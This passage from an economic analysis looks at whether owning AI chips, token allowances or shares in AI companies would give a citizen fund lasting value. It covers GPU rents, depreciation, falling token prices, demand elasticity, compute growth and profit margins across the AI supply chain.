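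At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. In December, brokers said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they didn't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The reports don't contradict each other outright, because monthly averages can be higher than in the spring while deals in the latest weeks are getting cheaper, but they make it unsafe to assume that this year's rise will continue into 2027.

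### The dispute over company accounts

In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, publicly challenged how the largest cloud companies account for their chips. Usvyatsky reports that Burry claimed they spread the cost of Nvidia equipment over five or six years when its economic life was two or three. Burry estimated that this would understate their depreciation, and so overstate their profits, by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

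Suppose a company buys a $30,000 chip and spreads the cost over six years, at $5,000 a year. If the chip earns money for only three years, the yearly cost should have been $10,000. The company therefore overstates its profit by $5,000 in each of those three years, then has to write off the remaining $15,000. Shareholders who left the profits in the company would end up with the same amount under either schedule, but citizens who received them as dividends would have spent part of the money needed for the next chip.

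Amazon had already moved closer to Burry's view by cutting the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, starting in January 2025. It cited the pace of development in AI. The change reduced its net income by $677 million in the first nine months of the year. Meanwhile, Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years. Usvyatsky expected more companies to follow Amazon but rejected the idea that a long estimate was fraud, since under accounting rules, managers are supposed to revise their estimates as evidence arrives. Many of the longer estimates also date from a time when data centres held mostly ordinary processors.

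Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100s shipped six years earlier were still in full use, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. Her reply is better evidence of how long the chips physically last than of how quickly they lose economic value. Full use shows that the rent exceeds the running costs, but the owner may still earn far too little to replace the chip.

Nvidia also argued that older chips would find new buyers as they moved from training to less demanding work. Kshirsagar accepted the logic but doubted that there were enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, the market for used chips was a fraction of that size, and many businesses rent AI instead of running their own machines. Nvidia was also releasing a new generation about once a year, so buyers would have to absorb each batch of old chips before the next. Kshirsagar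 cited Tesla, whose used cars lost 25% to 30% of their value in a year after it cut prices on new ones.

Kshirsagar cited a 70% fall in the H100's rental price, from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.50, or $2.10 on one index. Kshirsagar argued that owners were charging little more than their operating costs, and that once Blackwell chips were widely available, the H100 would be uneconomic at any price in data centres short of power.

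Contrary to that forecast, H100 rents rose in 2026 even as Blackwell became widely available. Resale demand also looked healthy. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* reports that sellers were asking 76% of the new price for refurbished H100 systems. But those are advertised prices, and they can be high simply because new systems are hard to get. Kshirsagar's argument applies when supply exceeds demand, which didn't happen for most of 2026, so the unsold servers of November may be its first proper test.

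Burry's two-to-three-year life now looks too short for the H100, which was in its fourth year in 2026 and earning more than it had a year earlier. The $176 billion estimate can't be judged yet, because it runs to 2028 and covers chips that companies bought much later. A B300 bought this year may not benefit from a second shortage halfway through its life, as an H100 bought in 2023 did.

Amazon's five-year estimate now looks cautious. The head of its cloud business said in February that it had not retired any A100 servers because customers still wanted them. If those machines keep earning after their value in the accounts reaches zero, Amazon will only have reported some profit later than it could have. A fund that pays dividends is better off underestimating how long its chips will earn money than overestimating it.

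Lambda, a specialist hosting company, already has chips like that. Its technology chief, Stephen Balaban, says in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* that people who predicted three- or five-year lives "have been wrong the entire time". The newsletter argues that Balaban gives the industry too much credit. Old chips would have rented for much less in 2026 without Claude Code and its OpenAI rival, Codex, and hosting companies can't know whether another use that large will come along. The newsletter also cites data from one fleet of identical chips in which effective depreciation differed by 30% to 45% between customers, so a fund would need to know how its tenants treat the machines.

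### AI revenue against depreciation

Rental prices show what a chip can earn today, but customers must eventually spend enough on AI to cover the cost of the whole industry's equipment. The research firm Exponential View estimated that AI sales outside China were $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and that depreciation on data centres and chips was $21 billion. Sales exceeded depreciation for the second quarter in a row, according to Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026).

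The remaining $4 billion has to cover electricity, staff and financing, and investors also want a return. By the formula for a lasting payout, the industry as a whole was probably earning nothing it could safely distribute.

The estimate also assumes that chips and other computer equipment last six years. If all the depreciation came from such equipment, a five-year life would raise it to $25.2 billion, eliminating the margin, and a four-year life would raise it to $31.5 billion. The true effect would be smaller because some of the money was spent on buildings, which last longer, but a one-year change is enough to reverse the result.

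Depreciation also lags behind spending. The biggest American technology companies plan to spend up to $725 billion this year, much of it on AI. Spread over six years, that would add as much as $30 billion a quarter to depreciation, more than the whole industry's total for the first quarter. AI sales are growing quickly and may well keep up, but a comparison for one quarter can't establish that.

Exponential View also found that an H100 still rented for almost 80% of its launch price, whereas Kshirsagar reports a 70% fall, mainly because the two start from different prices. A 2026 one-year contract at $2.40 is 79% of the early 2023 midpoint, but 70% below a peak price of $8 for immediate use. A fund that bought at the peak of a shortage and projected that $8 forward would have fallen far short of its forecast, even with a chip that held its contract value well.

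### How to tell a shortage from lasting value

The most direct test is whether rents hold after new capacity opens. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026, but the November reports suggest that some of it has been hard to fill. By contrast, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029. Even if the bank is right, the shortage would cover only about the first three years of a chip bought now.

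Prices for later delivery show what people with money at stake expect. CFA UK explains that forward prices above today's are consistent with growing demand or a lasting shortage, while lower ones suggest that traders expect more supply, weaker demand or both. Comparing contracts of different lengths gives similar information. Suppose 12-month and 24-month B200 contracts both cost $100 a year in May. After rises of 22% and 14%, they cost $122 and $114 a year in November. Two years at $114 cost $228, and subtracting $122 for the first year leaves $106 for the second. On this rough calculation, most of the rise since May disappears within twelve months.

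An exchange could make these expectations easier to see. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, planned to list contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices from 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*), but a review has delayed the launch. A fund could eventually use such contracts to fix part of its income in advance, though at the market's lower price for later years.

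Long contracts already show how large that discount can be. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collected prices per megawatt of capacity from company filings and presentations. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year. Recent three-year contracts paid more than $20 million a year, and five-year contracts paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. If the rent started at $40 million and fell by 33% a year, it would average about $21 million a year over five years, more than any of those five-year contracts paid.

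This doesn't prove the market expects a faster fall than 33%, because the deals involve different chips, dates and customers, and the companies don't all measure megawatts the same way. Owners also accept less in return for a guaranteed customer. But a forecast that multiplies today's short-term rent by five years will be far too high. Microsoft's five-year contract with the hosting company IREN pays about $48 million per megawatt in total, while building and equipping the site costs $43 million to $45 million per megawatt. IREN must still pay for power, staff and interest, so its profit depends heavily on what the building and chips are worth when the contract ends.

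However, some evidence suggests that old chips can keep earning money. CoreWeave, another hosting company, renewed a contract for its old A100s for three years at a price typical of one-year deals. A three-year commitment to an old chip is better evidence of durability than a record price paid for a week.

Lenders also have to estimate how long the chips will earn money, but they don't gain if the chips last longer than they expected. IREN borrowed at about 7.1% against its Microsoft contract and at 9% for chips that it rents to less creditworthy customers. It also collected 45% to 55% of the chips' cost in advance on recent contracts, compared with about a third from Microsoft. These terms mostly reflect the customer's creditworthiness. Hosting companies commonly match the length of the loan to the contract, so the lender doesn't need the chips to be worth much afterwards. Low-interest loans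 that were secured only on the chips and ran well beyond the contract would be much stronger evidence of lasting value.

The effect of electricity is harder to interpret because a shortage can raise or lower an old chip's value. While new data centres wait for a grid connection, the chips already running face less competition. Once new chips are easy to buy, the owner of a full data centre has a strong reason to replace the old ones. The grid connection keeps its value in both cases, so a fund that owned the site could install another generation of chips, while a fund that owned only chips in somebody else's building could be left with working chips and no power to run them.

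## Allow for AI getting cheaper and computing capacity growing

An old chip's output can keep rising, because developers find ways to do the same work with less computation. The estimates of a chip's earning life left this out, assuming that a chip does 100 units of work an hour both when new and three years later. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computation yields. Some of the gains come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Others come from better training data, or from "mixture of experts" designs, in which each token passes through only part of the model.

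Suppose better software triples the output of the chip in the earlier example, from four million tokens an hour to 12 million. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the chip cost of a million tokens falls from 50 cents to about 17 cents. If customers want only as many tokens as before, two-thirds of the chips are idle, and their owners will cut rents to attract work. If the lower price leads customers to use five times as many tokens, there aren't enough chips and rents rise.

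### How fast the price of AI work is falling

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about three each year, a figure still cited in this debate. The estimate is useful history, but the managers of a fund that rents chips to people running finished models need to know the price of completing a given task.

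Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it costs to reach a given score on a benchmark, which is a standard test for AI models. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model used on the test. The token count matters because a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, can cost more per question than an older model with dearer tokens. They then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted an equation of this form:

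**log(price) = a + b × score + c × time**

The score enters as the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and c gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. The results differ by test:

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after allowing for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
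| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues use the last two columns to separate the effect of better algorithms from other causes. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. If prices fall faster across all models than among open-weight ones, the difference probably comes from developers accepting thinner margins. On the mathematics test, that difference is a factor of about 2.5. Chips also got about 30% cheaper a year for the same performance, and dividing that out leaves a roughly threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Using the 49% yearly improvement in chips reported earlier instead gives about 3.1, so the choice of hardware estimate makes little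 difference.

The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the price of reaching a given science score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone would explain. They suspect that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities the test doesn't cover. That's plausible, but a chip owner's customers run many kinds of models, so the software on an average chip may be improving by much less than threefold.

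There is also some doubt about whether competition had already squeezed the margins on open-weight models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The number of companies running models for customers there rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and they charged widely different prices for the same open-weight model. If the new competitors drove down the lowest price, some of the threefold "algorithmic" gain was really a fall in margins.

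In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, which is above the central estimates in the table but inside the interval for mathematics. Its earlier estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues say their numbers are lower because they counted tokens used, started after the turbulent first years and had nearly ten times as many models per test. They also found large differences by level. The price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

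These rates may not last. Epoch AI has pointed out that very small models may never make good general agents, however well developers distil them, and that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in other uses. If so, the benchmark figures overstate how quickly useful work is getting cheaper.

### Why customers' bills haven't fallen tenfold

Most customers move up to better models as old abilities get cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years, yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025. They paid about $1 per million tokens they sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million it produced. A better model often cost the same per token as the one it replaced. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

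Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models (a fall of about 47% a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (about 36% a year), while flagship models showed no clear price trend.

The best models also use more tokens on each problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, the answer costs ten times as much. This has been good for chip owners, because developers and their customers have spent the savings from better algorithms on harder work.

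Only part of the market wants the most capable models. On OpenRouter, programmers chose models close to the best available, while people translating text used much weaker ones and paid about 17 cents per million tokens sent. In spring 2026 the head of Nvidia was insisting that an engineer on $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens, but by the summer more companies were trying to economise. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some customers were trading down to simpler models, that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and that Anthropic had also announced price cuts.

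### When a cheaper token means more work for chips

Price elasticity measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. Call it e, and suppose better software lets each chip produce g times as many tokens. The cost of a token falls by a factor of g. If competition passes the whole saving on, customers buy g^e times as many tokens. But each chip-hour now yields g times as many, so the number of chip-hours they need changes by:

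**g^e ÷ g = g^(e − 1)**

If e is exactly 1, customers spend all of the saving on more tokens, and demand for chip-hours doesn't change. If e is above 1, better software increases demand for chip-hours. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If e is below 1, demand for chip-hours falls and some chips become surplus.

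Exponential View has estimated that every 10% fall in token prices raises use by 12% to 18%, according to Kostov, in *The State of the AI Economy*, a forum post that passes on a newsletter's summary. To turn this into an elasticity, divide the logarithm of the change in use by the logarithm of the change in price:

**e = ln(1.12) ÷ −ln(0.9) ≈ 1.08, and e = ln(1.18) ÷ −ln(0.9) ≈ 1.57**

With these values, a tenfold improvement in software would raise demand for chip-hours by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.7. Higher demand would help chip owners, but the lower estimate has almost no room for error. After a 10% price cut, use has to rise by 11.1% just to keep spending level, and the bottom of Exponential View's range is less than one percentage point above that.

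### How far the estimate will stretch

A tenfold fall in price is the same as about 22 successive cuts of 10%. The formula assumes that customers respond to the last of these cuts just as strongly as to the first. This seems unlikely for a law firm, because once the software has reviewed every contract, a lower price gives the firm little reason to review them again. But tokens that cost a tenth as much might make it worthwhile to have AI agents monitor every contract continuously, and nobody can measure the demand for uses that don't exist yet.

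The summary of Exponential View's estimate doesn't give a method, and any estimate from these years has to account for models improving as they got cheaper. Someone who starts using an AI agent in the month its price falls may do so because it has finally become good enough. Attributing all of that new use to the price overstates e.

Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing companies that ran the same open-weight model on the same day, to hold quality constant. In their preferred version, a company that charged 1% less sold about 1.11% more tokens, and another version gave 1.08%. These estimates count customers who switched to a cheaper company without using any more AI, so they don't support Exponential View's lower figure. The elasticity of the whole market must be lower than these estimates, which are barely above 1, so Demirer and colleagues concluded that the Jevons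 paradox probably doesn't operate in the short run.

Even the company-level estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.22, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter also chooses the provider for some customers, partly by price, so the data include some decisions made by software.

The best argument for a higher elasticity is that customers need time to respond to lower prices. A company may take a year to decide to use AI, redesign a process around it and train its staff, and estimates based on day-to-day price changes miss that response. Demirer and colleagues accept that yearly price falls could raise use far more than their estimates imply. The long-run elasticity matters most for a fund that would own chips for several years, but there is no good measurement of it.

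Small differences in e compound quickly. Suppose software improves threefold every year for five years. Demand for chip-hours would grow about 23-fold if e is 1.57, but only about 55% if e is 1.08, and it would fall by two-thirds if e is 0.8. A plan that relies on cheaper tokens to support its chip income is therefore risky, because e could plausibly be above or below 1.

Prices can also fall for reasons that don't make existing chips more productive, and demand for computation can then rise instead of falling. On the science test, prices fell 5.3-fold a year, of which software accounts for perhaps 3.2-fold. With e at 0.8, customers would want about 3.8 times as much work, and because each chip would do 3.2 times as much, demand for computation would rise by about 19%. If prices had fallen only 3.2-fold, demand would have dropped by about 21%. But a developer can't keep cutting its margin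 forever, and when prices fall because new chips are cheaper, those chips compete with the old ones.

### How fast total capacity is growing

If a fund owned the same chips for years, its share of the world's computing capacity could still fall sharply. How much the share shrinks depends only on how fast everyone else adds capacity, so this would happen whether chip rents were rising or falling.

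The most quoted growth figure, 2.5 times a year, comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. It describes the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, not the total installed, which would rise every quarter even if sales stopped growing. Growth in sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

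Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total installed AI compute tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, companies had sold chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, but perhaps only the equivalent of 12 to 16 million was running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

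The two growth rates should converge. If the total tripled to 20 million during 2025, about 13.3 million of it was new that year. If additions grow 2.5 times a year, they reach 33 million in 2026 and bring the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. By 2028 the total would also be growing about 2.5 times a year. The table applies this and some other assumptions to a fund that bought chips at the end of 2025 and none after that. It ignores the retirement of old chips, which would make little difference because they would be a small part of the total.

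| Assumption | Total capacity after five years | Fund's share, compared with its original share |
|---|---|---|
| Total grows 2.5-fold a year | 98 times as much | 1.0% |
| Yearly sales grow 2.5-fold from their 2025 level | 108 times as much | 0.9% |
| Total keeps tripling | 243 times as much | 0.4% |
| Sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, then spending on chips stays level | 23 times as much | 4.4% |

A fund that started with 200,000 H100s would have owned 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In the first case, it would own about 0.01% five years later, even if every chip still worked.

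Growth of 2.5 times a year probably can't continue for five years without an enormous change in the economy. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so spending would have to rise by about 68% a year, or 13-fold over five years. Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. Thirteen times that would be around an eighth of current world output. But even if spending on chips stopped rising after 2026, as in the last row of the table, better chips would still dilute the fund's share by more than 95%.

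Measuring only raw computing power may understate how fast old chips' share of AI capacity shrinks. According to a November summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure includes memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. A fund that bought no new chips that year would keep 38% of its original share of computing capacity, but only 22% of its original share of capacity for agents, which have driven much of the recent demand.

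### What extra capacity does to rent

Dilution alone doesn't reduce anyone's income. If a city doubles in size, a family that owns one flat there has half its former share of the housing but may collect more rent. New computing capacity reduces a chip owner's income only if it grows faster than demand.

The elasticity formula can be extended to include this. Say that demand for computation at today's rental price grows by a factor D in a year, and capacity grows by a factor K. If K is larger, the rental price has to fall until customers want all the capacity. A lower rental price makes tokens cheaper, which raises demand with the same elasticity as before, so the market balances when:

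**new rental price ÷ old rental price = (D ÷ K)^(1/e)**

The table uses the example of a chip that rents for $2 an hour, in a year when software improves threefold and capacity grows 2.5-fold. The third column assumes that demand grows only because tokens get cheaper. The last column shows how much demand would have to grow from other causes, such as better models and new customers, to keep the rental price at $2.

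| Elasticity | Change in chip-hours wanted at $2 | Rental price a year later | Other growth in demand needed to keep it at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Down 20% | $0.48 | 3.1-fold |
| 1.0 | None | $0.80 | 2.5-fold |
| 1.08 | Up 9% | $0.93 | 2.3-fold |
| 1.57 | Up 87% | $1.66 | 1.3-fold |

Rent falls in every row, including the two where the Jevons paradox holds. An elasticity above 1 helps chip owners only if it raises demand by more than companies are adding capacity. In the top row, the chip doesn't cover its running costs of 50 cents an hour. Owners would start switching off old chips and cancelling orders for new ones, which would stop the price falling much further but wouldn't help anybody who had already paid for chips.

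In 2026, by contrast, rents rose, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying more capacity. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to supply tokens was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and demand for them about 10-fold, though the two are hard to compare directly. Lower prices alone can't explain that much growth in demand, because the average price per token barely changed in 2025. Demand grew largely because AI became able to do more, especially in programming.

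This is encouraging for a chip owner in the short term but worrying in the long term, because demand has to keep growing at about this pace for as long as capacity grows. Rents could halve after a single year in which models improve less than customers hoped while data centres ordered two years earlier open.

### Tokens, chip-hours and percentages under these growth rates

The three promises compared earlier were four million tokens a month, one hour a month on a particular chip, and a billionth of all compute. Each was worth $2 at the start. After the same year of threefold better software and 2.5-fold more capacity, their values depend on demand:

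| Monthly promise | Demand keeps up and rent stays at $2 | Total spending on compute stays level | Elasticity is 0.8 and nothing else adds demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | $0.67 | $0.27 | $0.16 |
| One hour on the original chip | $2.00 | $0.80 | $0.48 |
| One billionth of all compute | $5.00 | $2.00 | $1.21 |

The token allowance loses at least two-thirds of its resale value in each case because better software makes tokens cheaper to produce. Strong demand for AI can slow this decline but is unlikely to reverse it. After five such years, four million tokens would cost less than a cent to produce, even if rent stayed at $2.

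A chip-hour is worth its rental price. Its holder gains from better software only when customers use enough additional computing in response, and can lose a great deal when new capacity arrives all at once. A fund that buys chips once and rents them out is in the same position, but must also pay for electricity and upkeep.

The value of the percentage follows total spending on compute, so it can hold steady while rents collapse, as in the middle column. But somebody still has to pay for the extra capacity. If the fund doesn't, its share shrinks from a billionth to 0.4 of a billionth within the year, and its citizens are left with 80 cents, as in the row above.

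A token promise could instead specify the best model available at the time. Developers have tended to launch each new flagship at about the price of the last, so the allowance would probably keep more of its resale value, at the supplier's expense. But it might still cover less work each year. If the newest model uses five times as many tokens on a hard problem, an allowance that used to cover ten such problems a month would cover only two. The citizen could still switch to last year's model and solve the easier ones for a fraction of the price.

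## Find out who keeps the profit

Tokens and chip-hours are worth what people will pay for compute, but the value of a share depends on what the company has left after paying its suppliers, staff and lenders. AI companies spend much of their income on one another, so customers could spend far more on AI every year while the companies in a fund passed most of the extra money on to others.

### Follow $100 without counting it twice

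A customer pays $100 for an AI application. The application company passes $60 of it to a model developer, which passes $30 to a hosting company. Adding up the three companies' sales gives $190, although the customer spent only $100. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* uses this example to explain how Exponential View avoids double counting when it estimates AI revenue. It counts only what each company keeps:

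| Company | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Hosting company | $30 | – | $30 |

Economists call the amount in the last column value added, though strictly they would also subtract the hosting company's electricity cost from its $30 and credit it to the power supplier. Profit is what remains of value added after wages, interest, taxes and the wear on equipment.

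The difference can be large in practice. CoreWeave, a specialist hosting company, had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its operating income was $207 million and its interest costs were $846 million. In the same proportions, a hosting company that receives $30 spends $28.30 on operating costs, including depreciation, and has $1.70 left towards an interest bill of $6.90.

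Model developers are closer to breaking even. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million on $17.0 billion in the third. At those rates, a developer that received $60 would have made about $5 in the second quarter and lost about $2 in the third.

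The example omits Nvidia because the $30 already includes its income. A hosting company pays for its chips out of the rent they earn, so adding Nvidia's sales to the $100 would count the chips twice.

The 40/30/30 split is only an illustration. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* cites Exponential View's estimate that customers spent $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which applications kept $2.5 billion (about 8%), model developers $5 billion (about 17%) and data-centre operators $22.5 billion (75%). In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Exponential View's founder, Azeem Azhar, puts the developers' share for the same quarter at only 11%, up from 9% a year earlier. The two figures for developers probably rest on different definitions, and an outsider can't tell which is better. Both are small, and Azhar agrees that most of the value was going to hosting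 companies.

In that same quarter, Nvidia and other chip designers received nearly $100 billion, more than three times what customers spent on AI. The rest had to come from investors, lenders and the cloud companies' other businesses. DeLong calls many payments within the industry "very funny money". For example, Nvidia could invest $10 in a developer, which spends it on renting chips from a hosting company, which spends it on more Nvidia chips. Nvidia would then report $10 of sales even though no user had paid for anything. Something similar could happen with Anthropic. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer AMD, which all sell chips or computing capacity, agreed to invest $26 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

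### Profit and capital in each layer

Nvidia made by far the most profit. In the quarter it reported in November, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It kept 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as after-tax profit.

OpenAI is at the other extreme. Its IPO filing is still confidential and it will probably list in 2027, so the best figures come from leaked accounts for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of those costs went to one supplier, Microsoft, and that was more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

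Evidence on applications and energy is much weaker. DVC, an investment firm, puts the gross margin of AI applications at 50% and that of energy at 12%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying a product, before research, marketing and other overheads. DVC also estimates that compute takes between 30% and 75% of an application's revenue, so an average is a poor estimate for any one company.

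| Layer | Example | Revenue | Margin | Net result | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, 2025 | $122 billion | 60% gross | Profit, about 45% of revenue | $41 billion in the year |
| Chip design | Nvidia, quarter reported in November 2026 | $115.8 billion | About 75% gross in the year to January 2025 | Profit, $65.3 billion | Low for its size, as it owns no chip plants |
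| Hosting | CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | $3.66 billion | 6% operating | Loss, $709 million | $37–39 billion this year |
| Model development | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −3% operating | Loss, $23.3 billion | Little so far, but large commitments |
| Model development | OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −160% operating | Loss, $60.4 billion | Mostly rented |
| Applications | DVC's estimate | – | 50% gross | Unknown | Low |
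| Power | DVC's estimate | – | 12% | Unknown | High |

Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion loss was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares, so the operating loss is a better guide to the business. CoreWeave's accounts include interest on data centres that aren't yet earning anything. It expects revenue of about $13 billion this year and plans to spend nearly three times as much on new capacity.

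TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, is very profitable but spends a third of its revenue on plants and equipment. DeLong reports that chip designers paid it $22 billion in the first quarter, less than a quarter of what they received for their chips. Memory makers have also done well. According to figures quoted in the Excess Returns interview, memory rose from 2% of the cost of a data centre in 2021 to 18% now. Three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, and they have sold out a year ahead. But Azhar warns that memory shares have in the past lost years of gains when a shortage ended, so a fund that bought them now could be paying the peak price.

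Power still matters when energy margins are low. Regulators often limit what electricity networks can charge, so a shortage of grid connections may raise the value of a connected site far more than it raises the utility's profit. The site's owner can ask for higher rent each time a lease ends. Land without a connection is much easier to find, so its owner has little bargaining power.

### Shares in a chip designer are not like chips

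"Owning the hardware" could mean owning shares in Nvidia or owning the chips it sells. Shareholders have a claim on Nvidia's profit margin, which chip owners have already paid as part of the purchase price.

If Nvidia makes its average profit of 56% on a chip that sells for $30,000, about $16,900 of the price is profit and $13,100 covers its costs and tax. In the earlier estimate of chip life, a chip rented for $2 an hour at first, cost 50 cents an hour to run and lost a third of its rental price each year. If customers used that chip around the clock, it would earn about $24,900 more than its running costs over four years.

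| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Surplus over four years | $24,900 |
| Nvidia's costs and tax | −$13,100 |
| Total profit from the chip | $11,800 |
| Nvidia's share | $16,900 |
| Owner's share | −$5,100 |

Making and renting out the chip is profitable overall, but the owner loses money because Nvidia takes more than the total profit when it sells the chip. If a shortage kept the rental price at $2 for all four years, the surplus would be about $52,600 and the owner would make $22,600. Nvidia would make $16,900 on the chip in either case.

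If competition forced Nvidia to halve its profit on a $30,000 chip, the price would fall to about $21,500. A fund that hadn't bought yet would save $8,500, but one that had already paid $30,000 would have to compete with owners who had paid much less. If a fund held both Nvidia shares and last year's chips, both would lose value.

Shares have this problem too. Anyone who buys Nvidia shares on the stock market pays the seller for the profits that investors already expect, so the purchase earns an unusually high return only if Nvidia does better than that. The same is true of shares in AI developers. Anthropic's IPO on 20 November, at $83 a share, valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion after a quarter in which it made an operating loss (Anthropic, 2026). A fund has to spend public money to buy those expected profits unless it receives its shares through a tax.

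Some companies both design and own AI chips. Amazon said in November 2025 that its Trainium chips handled more than half of the tokens on Bedrock, its service for selling access to AI models. Amazon doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on those chips, and a fund with Amazon shares would own part of the saving. A fund that bought chips instead couldn't save money this way unless it was large enough to order its own design.

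### Do model developers capture the rent?

Many plans for a citizen stake target model developers, on the theory that whoever owns the best models will collect the economic rent from AI while hardware becomes an ordinary input. Anthropic's recent accounts give this theory some support.

Anthropic spent about two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and 55 cents in the first half of 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). In the second quarter alone, compute cost $5.6 billion against $11.6 billion of revenue, or 48% (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Compute's share of revenue couldn't have fallen so far if customers were simply paying for chips.

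Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin vary because analysts count different costs. PitchBook (2026) put it at about 44% for the second quarter. In *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimated a margin in the mid-60s on inference (running finished models for users), up from 38% in 2025 and −94% in 2024. The inference margin excludes the cost of the chips that train new models, but a developer that stopped training would soon have nothing distinctive to sell.

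Customers who buy model access directly for their own software also spend most of their money on a few suppliers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the most capable models bring in the vast majority of this revenue. Cloud companies compete for the right to sell these models. Amazon already offered Anthropic's models and recently added OpenAI's, while Microsoft added Anthropic's to the OpenAI models it already sold. A cloud company without a leading model can only rent out chips, which has lower margins.

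AI developers can also switch hosting companies. Azhar sees little that ties a customer to one host, and Anthropic buys capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Moving a model to a different kind of chip usually takes days, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Microsoft depends heavily on OpenAI, whose future payments under contract are 2.5 times the annual revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

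#### The third quarter of 2026

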